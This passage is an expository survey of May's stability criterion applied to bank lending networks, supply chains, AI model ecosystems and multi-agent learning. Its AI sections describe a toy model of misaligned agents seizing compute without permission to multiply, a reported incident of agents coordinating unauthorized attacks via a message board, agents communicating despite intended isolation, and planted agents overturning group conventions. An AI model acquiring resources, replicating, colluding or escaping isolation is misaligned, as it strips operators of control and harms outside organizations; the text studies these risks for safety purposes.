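Suppose banks A and B each have interbank leverage of 3, and all their interbank loans are to bank C, which lends nothing. Losses can travel from C to A and B but no further, so the eigenvalue is 0. Now A and B each move part of their lending from C to each other. No bank's leverage changes, but the loans between A and B form a loop. The table shows what happens after C loses 1% of its equity, assuming each bank's probability of default equals the share of its equity it has lost.

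| Share of lending moved | Largest eigenvalue | Final loss of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3% of equity |
| A quarter | 0.75 | 9% |
| A third | 1 | All of it, after 50 rounds |
| Half | 1.5 | All of it, after 9 rounds |

If A and B move half of their lending to each other, each has lent the other 1.5 times its own equity. C's loss first costs each of them 1.5% of its equity. They then write down their loans to each other, which raises the loss to 3.75%, then 7.1%, and so on. Each bank has spread its lending more widely and looks no riskier on its own, yet the system has become unstable.

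An eigenvalue above 1 does not guarantee collapse, because the table assumes the most pessimistic default probabilities the model allows. A real bank's chance of default hardly rises with small losses, but it rises much faster once the bank is already weak. If the probability is instead the square of the share of equity lost, a bank that has lost 10% of its equity has a 1% chance of default. With half the lending moved and an eigenvalue of 1.5, losses then stop growing as long as C loses less than a third of its equity, but A and B are both wiped out if it loses more.

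### Why harmless loops can combine

A network without loops always has an eigenvalue of zero. A single loop amplifies losses only if the product of its entries exceeds 1. International banking rules limit how much a bank can lend to any one borrower relative to its capital. This keeps every entry below 1, so no single loop can be unstable.

But loops that share banks can be unstable together. Bardoscia and colleagues point out that limiting each loan to 15% of the lender's equity is not enough to prevent instability in a network with a core of eight banks that all lend to one another. If each lends 14.5% of its equity to each of the other seven, the eigenvalue is 7 × 0.145, or 1.015. A bank that spreads its lending to comply with the limit may also create new loops.

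Adding links does not always raise the eigenvalue. Suppose A and B have already moved half of their lending. If they then redirect half of what they lend each other to a fourth bank that lends nothing, the eigenvalue falls from 1.5 to 0.75, because the new links create no loop and the existing loop becomes weaker.

Bardoscia and colleagues simulated this process with the 2013 balance sheets of the 50 largest listed banks in the European Union. They began with random networks that contained no loops, then added loans at random while keeping each bank's total lending and borrowing fixed. A network could become unstable with only 3% of the possible links, or about 74 loans. Some networks switched between stable and unstable several times, but all were unstable once every bank lent to every other.

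The simulation does not show that Europe's banks were unstable in 2013. Data on individual loans between banks are confidential, so the researchers had only each bank's totals and matched lenders with borrowers at random, which real banks do not do. They also assumed that lenders recovered nothing from borrowers that defaulted, which makes the eigenvalue as large as possible.

Adding banks can also destabilize a network. As a random network grows, the eigenvalue approaches the banks' average interbank leverage, so a large network is unstable if that average exceeds 1. A small network above this limit can be stable by chance, as with Gardner and Ashby's small systems, but the chance of this falls toward zero as more banks join.

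### Firms that depend on one another

Moran and Bouchaud (2019), in *May's Instability in Large Economies*, applied similar mathematics to firms that buy supplies from each other. For each unit of activity, firm i makes zᵢ units of its product and uses Jᵢⱼ units of firm j's product. Everything a firm makes goes either to other firms or to households, so

zᵢγᵢ − Σⱼ Jⱼᵢγⱼ = Cᵢ,

where γᵢ is the firm's level of activity and Cᵢ is what households buy from it. A similar equation sets prices, on the assumption that competition drives profits to zero.

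These equations have the same form as the equilibrium equations of a Lotka–Volterra community. Activity corresponds to abundance, productivity (z) to self-limitation, and household demand to a species' growth rate when rare. Demand from other firms acts like the benefit a species gets from mutualists. As in ecology, the equilibrium is feasible only if every quantity is positive.

Suppose a steel firm and a machine firm each need one unit of the other's product per unit of activity, and households want one unit of each product.

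| Units each firm makes per unit of activity | Activity needed | Total output of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 11 |
| 1.05 | 20 | 21 |
| 0.9 | Not feasible | – |

At a productivity of 1.1, each firm must make 11 units to deliver one to households, because the other firm uses the remaining 10. If productivity falls by less than 5%, to 1.05, the activity needed doubles. Below 1, the firms use more than they make and cannot supply households. The smallest eigenvalue of the economy's matrix is productivity minus 1, so it measures how far the economy is from this limit.

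In a random network where every firm has c suppliers and needs J units from each, productivity must exceed Jc. If products require more inputs and productivity does not rise, the economy eventually reaches this limit. Feasibility and stability fail at the same point in this model, whereas in large random ecosystems species start to die out well before May's limit.

The result depends on how easily firms can replace one input with another. Moran and Bouchaud found that the limit persists when firms can substitute a little, but disappears when they can substitute enough. The Cobb–Douglas model, a standard model in economics, assumes that firms can make up for less of one input by using more of another, and it always has a feasible equilibrium. As an example of inputs that are hard to replace, Moran and Bouchaud cite the 2011 tsunami in Japan, after which a shortage of a few seemingly minor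 components badly disrupted car production.

### Do economies drift towards the edge?

Moran and Bouchaud conjecture that economies repeatedly move close to this limit, which ecologists studying assembled communities call marginal stability. One reason is the arrival of new firms. Suppose the steel and machine firms have a productivity of 1.5, which gives an eigenvalue of 0.5. A software firm with the same productivity then enters. It needs half a unit of each older firm's product, and each of them needs half a unit of software. The eigenvalue falls to about 0.13, but only because the older firms now need software as well as everything they needed before. A newcomer that sold them a cheaper substitute for something they already used could raise the eigenvalue.

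Firms may also push the economy towards the limit by seeking profit. In the model, a profit margin has the same effect as lower productivity, so at a productivity of 1.1, a 10% margin lowers effective productivity to 0.99 and makes the economy infeasible. After a crisis, firms would accept lower margins until they forgot the danger. Firms can also save money by keeping fewer alternative suppliers, but this makes inputs harder to replace.

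In simulations of 1,500 firms close to the limit, a small shock to one firm could cause many others to fail. When firms had similar productivity, a crisis usually affected nearly all of them. When productivity varied widely, crises came in all sizes, and a few firms became very large, as in real economies. This could explain why economies fluctuate so much without an obvious large shock. But Moran and Bouchaud set average productivity so that the eigenvalue was almost zero, so the simulations show what happens at the limit but don't show that economies move there. The model is also static. A firm counts as failed when its equilibrium price becomes negative, and firms cannot look for new suppliers.

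Seven years later, Bouchaud (2026), in *Non-Equilibrium Economics*, still presents the idea as a conjecture. He describes this and related models as plausible scenarios and says there is no "smoking gun", meaning no precise prediction that data clearly confirm. Large fluctuations would not confirm it, because a chaotic economy far from the limit could also produce them. Near the limit, however, crises should come in all sizes and fluctuations should be linked over long periods, and researchers could look for both patterns in data. Some estimates fit this picture. In one study of inflation, each price rise triggered about 0.9 others on average, close to the value of 1 at which such chains can continue indefinitely. Bouchaud argues that economists who assume a stable equilibrium should bear the burden of proof, but this does not make the alternative more likely.

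His review also describes a 2026 model of supply chains in which firms keep spare stock to cope with shortages. Because stock is expensive, competition encourages firms to hold less, until shortages start to spread through the whole network. Having enough alternative suppliers can eliminate this danger. Diversification had opposite effects in the two kinds of network because a firm with a backup supplier can keep working if its main one fails, whereas a bank that lends to more borrowers can lose money through any of them.

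### Why the later models are stronger

Haldane and May borrowed May's conclusion, but the later researchers worked out what his variables would mean in a bank or a firm and found that his formula did not apply there.

| | Random ecosystem | Bank network | Firm network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Abundance | Share of equity lost | Level of activity |
| Matrix entry | Effect on another species' growth | Loan divided by the lender's equity | Input needed per unit of activity |
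| Signs of the interactions | Positive and negative | All positive | All positive |
| Condition in a large random network | σ√(SC) < d | Average interbank leverage < 1 | Jc < z |

May's limit depends on the square root of the number of links because positive and negative effects largely cancel. Loans only pass on losses and supplies only add to demand, so their effects add up without cancelling. In the core of eight banks, using 0.145 as the interaction strength in May's formula gives 0.145 × √7, or 0.38, which would put the network well within the limit, but the actual eigenvalue is 1.015, just beyond it.

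The bank model is also closer to being tested on real data. Bardoscia and colleagues note that regulators often have the data on individual loans that researchers lack, and could calculate the eigenvalue for several assumed recovery rates much faster than they can run a full stress test. Moran and Bouchaud say their model of the economy needs realistic behaviour over time before anyone can fit it to data.

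## Which parts of the ecological model have a counterpart among AI systems?

The models of banks and firms are persuasive because every entry in their matrices has a definite meaning, such as a loan divided by the lender's equity. Early comparisons between AI and ecosystems were less precise. In *A synergistic future for AI and ecology*, Han, Varshney and colleagues (2023) argued that ecosystems withstand disturbance because their members' roles overlap and change with circumstances. They suggested that AI designers could imitate this with feedback loops and redundant pathways. Their advice is about making a single AI system robust and does not treat many AI systems as a community.

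*Model Medicine* (2026) comes closer by proposing a field called model ecology, which would study how AI models compete, cooperate or prey on one another through adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model fail). But applying May's criterion to AI systems first requires deciding what each of its variables stands for.

### Candidates for each variable

| Ecological variable | Possible counterpart | Difficulty |
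|---|---|---|
| Species | A model, a product or a running agent | Each choice gives a different S |
| Abundance | Running instances, usage or compute | These can move in opposite directions |
| Link | Messages, shared data, competition for users, attacks | Effects through data or markets leave no direct record |
| Interaction strength (σ) | Effect of a small change in one system on another's growth or errors | Someone has to change one system and watch the others |
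| Self-limitation (d) | Rising costs, budgets, rate limits | Some limits have no effect until a system reaches them |
| Equilibrium | Steady usage, prices or error rates | New models may arrive before anything settles |

Even if we call an attack on an AI model "predation", it may lack the feedback that stabilizes predator and prey populations. Foxes starve when rabbits run out, but an attacker may lose nothing when targets become scarce.

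Costs count as self-limitation only if the cost per request rises as a system grows. The first grass grew at the rate x(3 − 2x − y), and its self-limitation came from the 2. A flat price per request would lower the 3, which slows growth at every size, while a price that rose with use would increase the 2. A rate limit changes neither number while use stays below it. An agent limited to 1,000 requests an hour can go from 600 to 700 as easily as it could without the limit, so the limit adds nothing to d in that range.

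Whether systems share a limit also matters. In the usual Lotka–Volterra model, each species has its own carrying capacity, but *Models of Ecological Fitting* (2026) replaces these with one capacity that all species share. The equivalent for AI services is a common pool of computing power instead of a separate budget for each service.

Suppose two services use 50 units of compute each. If each has its own budget of 50, a service that rises to 60 falls back, whatever the other does. If they share a pool of 100 and have no other limits, a split of 60 and 40 persists, because the pool is full and neither service grows or shrinks. The total is stable, but the eigenvalue for the balance between the services is zero, the boundary between stability and instability.

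### How many species are there?

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish AI models. One tree begins with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and includes 146 models that developers derived from it over several generations. The number of species in this tree, S, is 147 if every published model is a species, but 1 if only the original counts. Of the 18 models that developers made directly from Granite 3.1, 13 are quantizations, which store the same model at lower numerical precision.

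Counting running agents gives different numbers again. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) reports that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a famous unsolved math problem. If all the agents used one model, S could be 10,000 (counting agents) or 1 (counting models). The theory in the paper counts active systems, but treats a controller and its subagents as one unit when they act as one system. If each controller directed 99 subagents, the 10,000 agents would count as 100 units by that rule.

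Counting the same system differently changes S but not the system's stability, so the other variables must change too. Suppose 100 identical agents each have a self-limitation of 1, and each slows every other by 0.01 because they share a server. Treated as a single species, they have a self-limitation of 1 + 99 × 0.01, or 1.99. Competition between agents is now part of d, and the description no longer includes shifts of work from one agent to another. An engineer can use this description to study the total load on the server, but not to check whether one agent will crowd out the rest.

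There is therefore no single S for "the AI ecosystem". The right unit to count depends on the question, and so does the result of May's criterion.

### Identical copies and shared updates

Copies of an AI model can be identical, unlike two foxes, which always differ a little. This undermines the portfolio effect, which requires components that do badly at different times. Ten copies that fail on exactly the same inputs have an effective number of 1. Exact copying also removes the variation that natural selection needs. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) points out that a language model that copies its own weights perfectly can therefore multiply but not evolve.

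In practice, copies of a model receive different instructions, tools and memories, which may make their failures less alike. Models that developers have modified differ more, though perhaps less than their number suggests. Laufer and colleagues found that models from the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did. Two models fine-tuned (trained further on new data) from the same parent were on average more like each other than like the parent, because fine-tuning tended to change them in the same direction. But the study compared descriptions of the models, such as their licences, languages and tasks, so it does not show whether related models make the same mistakes.

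A provider can also update every copy of a model at once. May's criterion assumes that interactions are fixed, but an update can change them wherever the model runs. Modules offer little protection against a faulty update that reaches all of them. Suppose each of ten separate groups of agents has a 10% chance of a serious fault this month. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the faults are independent, but one in ten if a shared update is the only source of faults.

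Loreau and de Mazancourt's formula for the variability of total biomass includes a term for species' shared responses to the weather. An update could similarly affect many AI systems together. A provider could release an update to a few users first, which would give it time to find a fault before the update reached every group.

### No food pyramid and little selection

The biomass pyramid that helps to stabilize soil food webs exists because animals lose energy at every feeding step. AI systems need electricity, but no comparable loss makes models that check other models' work a tenth as common as the models they check. The soil results therefore give no reason to expect a stabilizing arrangement of links among AI systems.

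Designers could impose an energy budget. In the speculative design of *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026), computing units gain energy by processing data, reproduce when they have enough and disappear when they run out. This budget would limit their numbers but would not by itself create a pyramid, because a pyramid forms when organisms feed on one another, and these units feed on data.

AI systems have also had little time to lose the members that cannot coexist with the rest. In Bunin's model, the largest pools came within May's limit only because many species died out. The 1.86 million AI models on Hugging Face have not been reduced in this way, because a model can stay there even if nobody uses it. Rain forests had already lasted, so they were good evidence that some complex systems do, but a group of agents that started work last week provides no such evidence.

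*Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026) suggests that competing learners might quickly become specialists. In its algorithm, only the best-performing agent in each round learns from that round. Two agents with the same strategy cannot both win, so the agents come to specialize in different conditions, even without a bonus for doing so. This result depends on the designers' chosen rule, which prevents losers from copying the winner's improvement. Developers who can imitate a successful rival may instead make their systems more alike.

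### Coordination, speed and intervention

In May's model, effects with random signs largely cancel, but agents that plan and communicate can deliberately push in the same direction. Crawley and Tanaka cite an incident in which OpenAI's agents used a message board to share what they had found and to coordinate unauthorized attacks on other organizations' systems. Communication could also stabilize the system, for example by helping agents avoid overloading the same server. In either case, the links between agents are no longer independent random numbers, so May's criterion may not apply.

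Links between agents can also change within hours, so Neil Johnson's objection about fast-changing financial links applies here too. A sequence of networks can be unstable even when each network in it is stable. Suppose agent B works from agent A's output in one hour, A works from B's output in the next, and they keep alternating. Each handover doubles any error. The network in any given hour has no loop, so its eigenvalue is zero, and an error would stop spreading if that network stayed in place. But because the direction alternates, an error of 1 in A becomes 2 in B, then 4 in A, then 8 in B.

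Ecologists already have models with changing links, such as Kondoh's food webs, but the results depend on the rule for switching links. To build such a model of AI agents, researchers would have to find out how the agents choose which others to rely on.

Operators of AI systems can also intervene, whereas May asked whether a community recovers by itself. A group of agents could fail his criterion and still be safe if someone can slow it down or switch it off in time. Access to a model can be suspended faster than most ecologists could remove a species. For example, according to the forum post *The Next Ecology*, the US government suspended access to two of Anthropic's Claude models from 12 to 30 June 2026.

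Intervention by an operator acts like self-limitation with a delay. If a fault doubles every hour, it is 8 times its original size after three hours and about 1,000 times after ten, so the benefit of intervening depends on how soon the operator notices the fault. Switching off a widely used model is also a large disturbance, because it affects every system that relies on the model.

### When growth feeds on numbers

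In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) propose using indicators from theoretical ecology to assess AI risk. They derive three indicators as examples from models of populations and ecosystems, and discuss the limits of the analysis and what it could contribute to AI governance. Regulators who used such indicators would first have to agree on what counts as a population, since the same agents can be counted as 10,000, 100 or 1.

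Crawley and Tanaka settle that question at the start by defining a unit, and then model a single population. They consider misaligned agents, meaning agents that pursue goals their developers did not intend, which acquire computing resources without permission and use them to run more agents. If time is measured in attempts to do this, a population of N units changes at the rate

dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ].

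Here p(N) is the probability that a joint attempt succeeds, κ is the number of new units per existing unit after a success, and μ is the share of units lost during an attempt, for example because someone shuts them down.

If units work alone, their chance of success does not depend on the population size N, so the population either grows at every size or shrinks at every size. If collaboration makes success more likely, a small population can shrink while a large one grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

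In Crawley and Tanaka's illustration, 16 units succeed 10% of the time, and the population needs a success rate of 20% to grow. Each doubling of the population lowers the chance of failure by about 2.4% of its current value, so the population needs about 463 units to start growing. A laboratory that tested only 16 would see the population shrink, and could wrongly conclude that a larger one would shrink too.

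At the threshold of 463 units, gains equal losses, so the population is at equilibrium, but any increase leads to further growth. Unlike the species in May's model, which limit their own growth, this population reinforces its own, so it would be unstable even without links to any other population.

The threshold is very sensitive to the benefit of collaboration. If each doubling lowered the chance of failure by 4.7% instead of 2.4%, the threshold would fall from 463 to about 86. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their curve to OpenAI's results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a software security test. The fitted values would put the threshold in this example between about 90 and 1,800 units. Each fit used only three data points, and the test did not measure whether agents could add to their own numbers.

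The model also assumes that resources never become scarce and that the share of units lost does not rise with population size. Crawley and Tanaka relax a different assumption by letting large groups obstruct their own work. If useful work peaks at 1,500 units, the population grows only when it has between about 761 and 2,610 units. It would then settle at the upper figure, where self-limitation is positive again.

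Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and do not claim that any existing population is near a threshold. They recommend that laboratories increase the number of agents gradually in controlled environments, measure how success changes, and repeat the estimate for each new generation of models. This advice does not depend on the figure of 463, only on the possibility that a large group behaves differently from a small one. The theory has only one population, so it does not test May's claim about many interacting species.

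### Is a stable AI ecosystem a good one?

In Crawley and Tanaka's model, the best outcome is that the population dies out. Conservationists have reason to value stability in an ecosystem because they usually want native species to persist, though not invaders or pests. There is less reason to value it among AI systems. A network of agents that commits fraud could easily meet May's criterion if its members were weakly linked and strongly self-limiting. A market in which everyone relies on the same flawed model could also be stable, and harmful for that reason. If a safer model drives an unsafe one out of use, this is a loss when measured by persistence.

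*AI Ecosystems for Human Flourishing* uses the ecosystem metaphor more broadly, to cover the people and organizations involved with AI as well as the technology, and its aim is human flourishing. If that is the aim, the persistence of an AI system matters only as far as it helps people. For example, a hospital that uses several models to read scans needs to keep its rate of correct diagnoses high. It can replace all of them over time, and should remove any model that makes the diagnoses worse.

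## Does learning become unstable when many agents learn at once?

AI agents can change in behaviour as well as in number. When a trading program adjusts to its results, it changes the results of other programs, which adjust in turn. Each program is learning about conditions that keep changing, so the programs' behaviour may never settle.

Researchers study this problem with game theory, in which a game is a situation where each player's payoff depends on the other players' choices as well as its own. Suppose two software agents each choose between two file formats, and each gets a payoff of 1 if they choose the same format and 0 if they don't. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices that no player can improve on by changing its own choice alone. This game has three: both agents use the first format, both use the second, or both choose by tossing a coin. When both toss a coin, each agent's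 payoff averages only 0.5, but neither can do better by changing alone.

### A simple learning rule

Most of the research below uses versions of one learning rule. An agent keeps a score for each action. After each round, it reduces every score by a fraction α, its rate of forgetting, and adds the payoff that each action would have earned. It then picks an action at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(β × score). If β is zero, it ignores the scores, and if β is large, it nearly always picks the action with the highest score.

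Suppose the first format keeps earning 1 more per round than the second. The gap between their scores grows until it reaches 1/α, where forgetting offsets each round's gain. With α and β both at 0.1, the gap is 10 and the agent picks the first format 73% of the time. If α is 0.01 instead, the gap is 100 and the agent picks the first format over 99.99% of the time. An agent with a long memory therefore reacts strongly to a small but lasting advantage.

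When learning is slow, the outcome depends on the exploration rate, T = α/β. An agent with a high T keeps trying actions that have done worse. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, describe forgetting as a damping force that pulls each player back towards using all its actions equally. Self-limitation has the same damping effect in May's model.

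### Random games between two players

If two players have 50 possible actions each, their game has 2,500 outcomes and 5,000 payoffs, too many to study one by one. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) took the same approach that May had taken to the community matrix. They drew the payoffs at random, kept them fixed while the players learned, and looked for what typically happened.

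One number, Γ, describes how competitive such a game is. It is the correlation between the two players' payoffs for the same outcome. At −1, one player's gain is always the other's loss (a zero-sum game). At 0 their payoffs are unrelated, and at +1 they are identical. Learning had three typical results:

| | High exploration (short memory) | Low exploration (long memory) |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs mostly opposed (Γ below 0) | One stable outcome | Cycles or chaos |
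| Payoffs mostly shared (Γ above 0) | One stable outcome | Many stable outcomes |

Similar behaviours appeared in Bunin's model of assembled communities. Strong competition also helps stabilise learning, much as predator–prey links help stabilise a food web. In an exactly zero-sum game with two players, learning stabilises if the players forget past play, even slowly.

In the chaotic games, the players' strategies never settled, and tiny differences at the start led to different behaviour later. A player could favour an action for a while and then play it with a probability as low as 10⁻⁷². Payoffs alternated between periods of small changes and bursts of large ones, as prices do in financial markets.

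Galla and Farmer conjectured that some games are unlearnable by any method. If play follows a simple cycle, an observer can find similar moments in the past and predict the next move. But in many of these games, the pattern of play had so many dimensions that no realistic amount of data would be enough to predict it. The conjecture goes further than their evidence, which comes from one family of learning rules. In their model, play in the same game becomes stable when the players forget quickly enough, so the conjecture can hold only for players that respond strongly to what they have learned.

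### More players

Sanders and colleagues extended the model to any number of players, p, with each player's payoff depending on the choices of all the others. If payoffs are unrelated and each player has very many actions, learning settles on a single outcome only when

T > √(e(p − 1)),

where e is about 2.718 and T is in units that adjust for the number of actions. The threshold is about 1.6 for two players, 6.2 for 15 and 16.4 for 100. As in May's criterion, the square root appears because random effects partly cancel.

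For any fixed exploration rate, learning therefore fails to settle once there are enough players, and in this sense the stable region shrinks to nothing. The players could always restore stability by exploring more, but they would make less use of what they had learned. With three or more players, learning fails to settle even in zero-sum games when exploration is low.

The evidence for large numbers of players is almost entirely mathematical. A game with ten players and ten actions each has 100 billion payoffs, so Sanders and colleagues simulated at most five players, with four actions each. In those small games, the formula somewhat overestimated how much exploration was needed. Their calculation also covers only games in which payoffs are unrelated or opposed.

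### Rings and fully connected networks

Few real agents interact with every other agent. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2023), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning*, studied network games, in which each agent plays a separate two-player game with each of its neighbours and adds up the payoffs. They proved that learning converges to a single outcome if every agent's exploration rate satisfies

T > ½ δ‖G‖.

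Here δ measures how far the payoffs of two neighbours are from cancelling, and is zero if every pair plays a zero-sum game. ‖G‖ is the norm of the network, which in this result is the largest number of neighbours any agent has. It is 2 in a ring of any size and N − 1 in a fully connected network of N agents. Going from 15 agents to 100 therefore leaves the requirement unchanged in a ring, but in a fully connected network it raises the requirement about sevenfold, from 14 to 99 times ½δ.

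*On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2024) later added a sharper condition for networks in which every pair plays the same game. It replaces the largest number of neighbours with the leading eigenvalue of the table of links. In a star, where one central agent is linked to all the others, the largest number of neighbours is again N − 1, but the eigenvalue is only √(N − 1).

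The file-format game shows how cautious the guarantee is. Suppose each agent earns 1 for every neighbour that uses the same format. Then δ is 2, so the exploration that guarantees convergence equals the norm. The amount actually needed for a single stable outcome is half of that:

| Network | Guaranteed to converge above, 15 agents | Guaranteed to converge above, 100 agents | Actually needed, 15 agents | Actually needed, 100 agents |
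|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Star | 3.7 | 9.9 | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| Fully connected | 14 | 99 | 7 | 49.5 |

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a network that fails it may still converge. Even when agents don't converge on a single outcome, their learning isn't necessarily chaotic. With less exploration than the table requires, agents in this game settle on one of several outcomes, such as all using the first format.

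The steep rise in the fully connected network also depends on summing payoffs across neighbours. Each extra neighbour adds a payoff as large as the others, so an agent with 99 neighbours can gain or lose far more than an agent with two. If each agent earned the average payoff instead, the guarantee would require the same amount of exploration in a ring and in a fully connected network. May had likewise concluded that a species with many links can be stable if the links are weak.

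Agents can also converge on a poor outcome. In the format game, exploration high enough to guarantee a single outcome leads every agent to choose between the two formats at random, with equal probability. Neighbours then match half the time, although they would always match if all the agents used one format. More generally, Hussain and colleagues show that the stable outcome is only approximately a Nash equilibrium. They propose that a central coordinator choose exploration rates that bring the agents closer to a Nash equilibrium while keeping learning stable.

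### What happens in a typical network

A guarantee has to cover the worst case, in which all of an agent's neighbours push it the same way. In *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, Hussain and Belardinelli (2024) instead studied the typical case, using random payoffs and networks in which every agent has the same number of neighbours. They derived a condition that exploration must meet for learning to be stable. The condition depends on the number of neighbours but not on the total number of agents, just as May's criterion depends on links per species.

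When payoffs are unrelated, their equations imply that the exploration needed grows with the square root of the number of neighbours. Going from 14 to 99 neighbours then multiplies it by about 2.7, compared with seven for the guarantee. The theory is exact only when agents have very many actions, but simulations with fewer actions gave similar results.

Many real decisions have only two options, such as whether to buy or sell. Chan and Galla (2026), in *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game*, examined this case. In the game, which Garnier-Brun, Benzaquen and Bouchaud introduced, each player picks one of two actions and uses it against all the others at once. It takes its name from a physical model of magnets whose atoms point either up or down. If no player has a built-in preference for one action, learning settles when

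T > σ(1 + Γ)/2,

where σ is the typical combined effect of all the other players on the payoff difference between a player's two actions.

This is the criterion for random ecosystems with correlated interactions, σ√(SC)(1 + ρ) < d, with Γ in place of the correlation ρ and 2T in place of self-limitation, d. The match is exact because, near the point where every player chooses by coin toss, learning follows the same equations as small disturbances in an ecosystem. With Γ at −0.5 and σ at 1, the threshold exploration rate is 0.25. In simulations of 100 players, learning settled when the rate was 0.3 and kept fluctuating when it was 0.1.

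Chan and Galla weaken each pairwise game as they add players, which keeps σ constant. If the games kept their strength, σ would grow with the square root of the number of opponents, and a large enough group would always cross the threshold.

They also found two changes that usually make learning more stable. One is giving players a stronger preference for one action, which makes them respond less to other players. The other is charging a participation fee to players who can sit out a round, which reduces their activity and stabilizes the whole system. But when the fee was small, adding players who can sit out could first destabilize learning and then stabilize it again.

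### When the number of agents changes

Operators can also create and remove agents while a system is running. Garnier (2026), in *Agentic Hives*, models this with equations from the economics of growth. Agents belong to families, such as planning or checking, and a central controller divides computing power and memory among them. The number of agents in family j changes at the rate

dNⱼ/dt = VⱼNⱼ,

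where Vⱼ is the value of one more agent in that family, minus its cost.

Garnier proves that such a system has at least one equilibrium. Using the disc test that Patil and Meena used, he also shows that the system is stable if each family's growth slows with its own size by more than the other families can disturb it. Both results rest on standard assumptions about diminishing returns.

The claim that agent populations can go through endless cycles of growth and decline has much weaker support. Garnier's theorem states that cycles appear if a pair of complex eigenvalues crosses from negative to positive real parts, but it assumes that this crossing occurs. The example in the appendix gives no parameter values, and it cannot work as described because the eigenvalues for two families with diminishing returns always have a negative sum.

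Garnier's numerical examples of cycles and multiple equilibria do not follow from his equations either. The examples use a logarithmic measure of value, so VⱼNⱼ simplifies to wⱼηⱼ − cⱼNⱼ, where w is the weight on the family's output, η its returns to scale and c the cost of an agent. Each family then settles at wη/c agents, whatever the other families do. The first family in his basic example should therefore settle at 0.35 × 0.7 / 1, or about a quarter of an agent, but he reports 4.2.

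The model also assumes that agents have no goals of their own, that the controller knows how productive every family is, and that the numbers of agents change smoothly. Garnier calls the work purely theoretical and has not measured any of its parameters in a real system.

### How closely AI agents fit these models

In all the learning models above, payoffs stay fixed while agents learn, but a trading program faces new competitors and new products, so its best action can change even if every other program keeps the same strategy. In the models, each agent also knows what its unused actions would have earned. An AI agent that sends a customer one offer usually cannot see how the customer would have answered another.

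Most of the formulas assume that agents learn in very small steps, but faster learning can itself cause instability. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* gives an example with two equally large groups of agents, one of which learns three times as fast as the other. Their behaviour settles when both groups learn slowly, but becomes unstable or chaotic when both learning rates rise by the same factor.

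These models fit programs that keep adjusting to their results, such as some pricing and trading algorithms, better than they fit language models. A deployed language model usually keeps the same weights (the numbers set during training) while it interacts with others. It can still react to the conversation or to notes from earlier tasks, but its reactions need not follow the scoring rule above and have no obvious equivalent of α or β. Retraining a model on recent results is closer to the rule, with each new version as one large step. Learning how groups of language models behave between updates requires experiments with the models themselves.

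## What happens when many language-model agents interact?

In several experiments published in 2026, researchers gave groups of language-model agents a shared task and changed one feature of the group. The simplest change is to add agents, which raises S, the number of components. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), performance rose and then fell as researchers added agents that ran on the same model. The group's output generally became less stable as it grew. Beyond a certain size, the output could become more stable again because the group failed consistently, so stable output doesn't show that a group works well.

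### Agreement and takeover

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, varied the links between agents playing a naming game. In each meeting, two agents each pick one of two words, and both score if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. Agents have no incentive to make the whole group agree, but the group usually does.

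Running up to 100,000 live models would have cost too much, so the team used behaviour rules that Flint and other colleagues had extracted from four older models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. For every possible memory, a rule gives the probability that the model picks each word. These rules had closely reproduced the results of simulations with the models themselves.

Connectance (C) is 1 in a fully connected group and about 0.0004 in a group of 10,000 agents with four partners each. With four partners each, QwQ agents took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long to agree as in a fully connected group, depending on the words. With 16 partners each, they took at most 1.8 times as long, even though C was only 0.0016. GPT-4o and Phi-4 agents also agreed faster with more links.

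The links sometimes changed the outcome as well as the speed. Fully connected GPT-4o agents nearly always settled on "tall" over "short", but with four partners each they nearly always settled on "short". Fully connected Llama agents never agreed on "young" or "old", but they always did when each had four fixed partners. If the researchers reshuffled the partners at random before every meeting, agreement failed again. (This is unlike the switching in food webs, where animals choose their new partners.)

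To measure resistance, the team started with a group that agreed on one word and added agents that always used the other word. The table shows how many added agents it took to overturn the convention in a network of 10,000 agents with a few large hubs.

| Position of the planted agents | Median share needed | Number of agents | Their share of all link ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-connected positions | 2.6% | 260 | 16% |
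| Random positions | 16% | 1,600 | 16% |
| Least-connected positions | 34.9% | 3,490 | 17% |

The last column follows from the network's distribution of links. An agent with 50 partners holds 50 link ends and takes part in proportionally more meetings. The near-equal shares suggest that planted agents, however few, succeed when they take part in enough of the group's conversations. The medians for a second network, which had no large hubs, were 12% to 13% and fit the same pattern. These medians pool four models and eleven pairs of words, so the pattern may not hold for each model.

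Fewer links usually made a group's convention easier to overturn. Among Phi-4 agents, randomly placed planted agents had to make up 29% of a fully connected group to overturn the stronger of two words, but only 13% of a group in which each agent had four partners. Llama agents showed the reverse, with 24% needed in the fully connected group and 31% in the group with four partners each. Every link in this game rewards two agents for using the same word, whereas May's links push in random directions, so his criterion doesn't imply that more links would weaken a convention here.

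Two of the conventions among Llama agents, "her" and "short", collapsed without any planted agents. They were unstable from the start, so the number of planted agents does not measure their resistance.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI test exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July 2026, though they were meant to be isolated from one another. Their connectance was therefore above the intended level of zero.

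### Bank runs among agents

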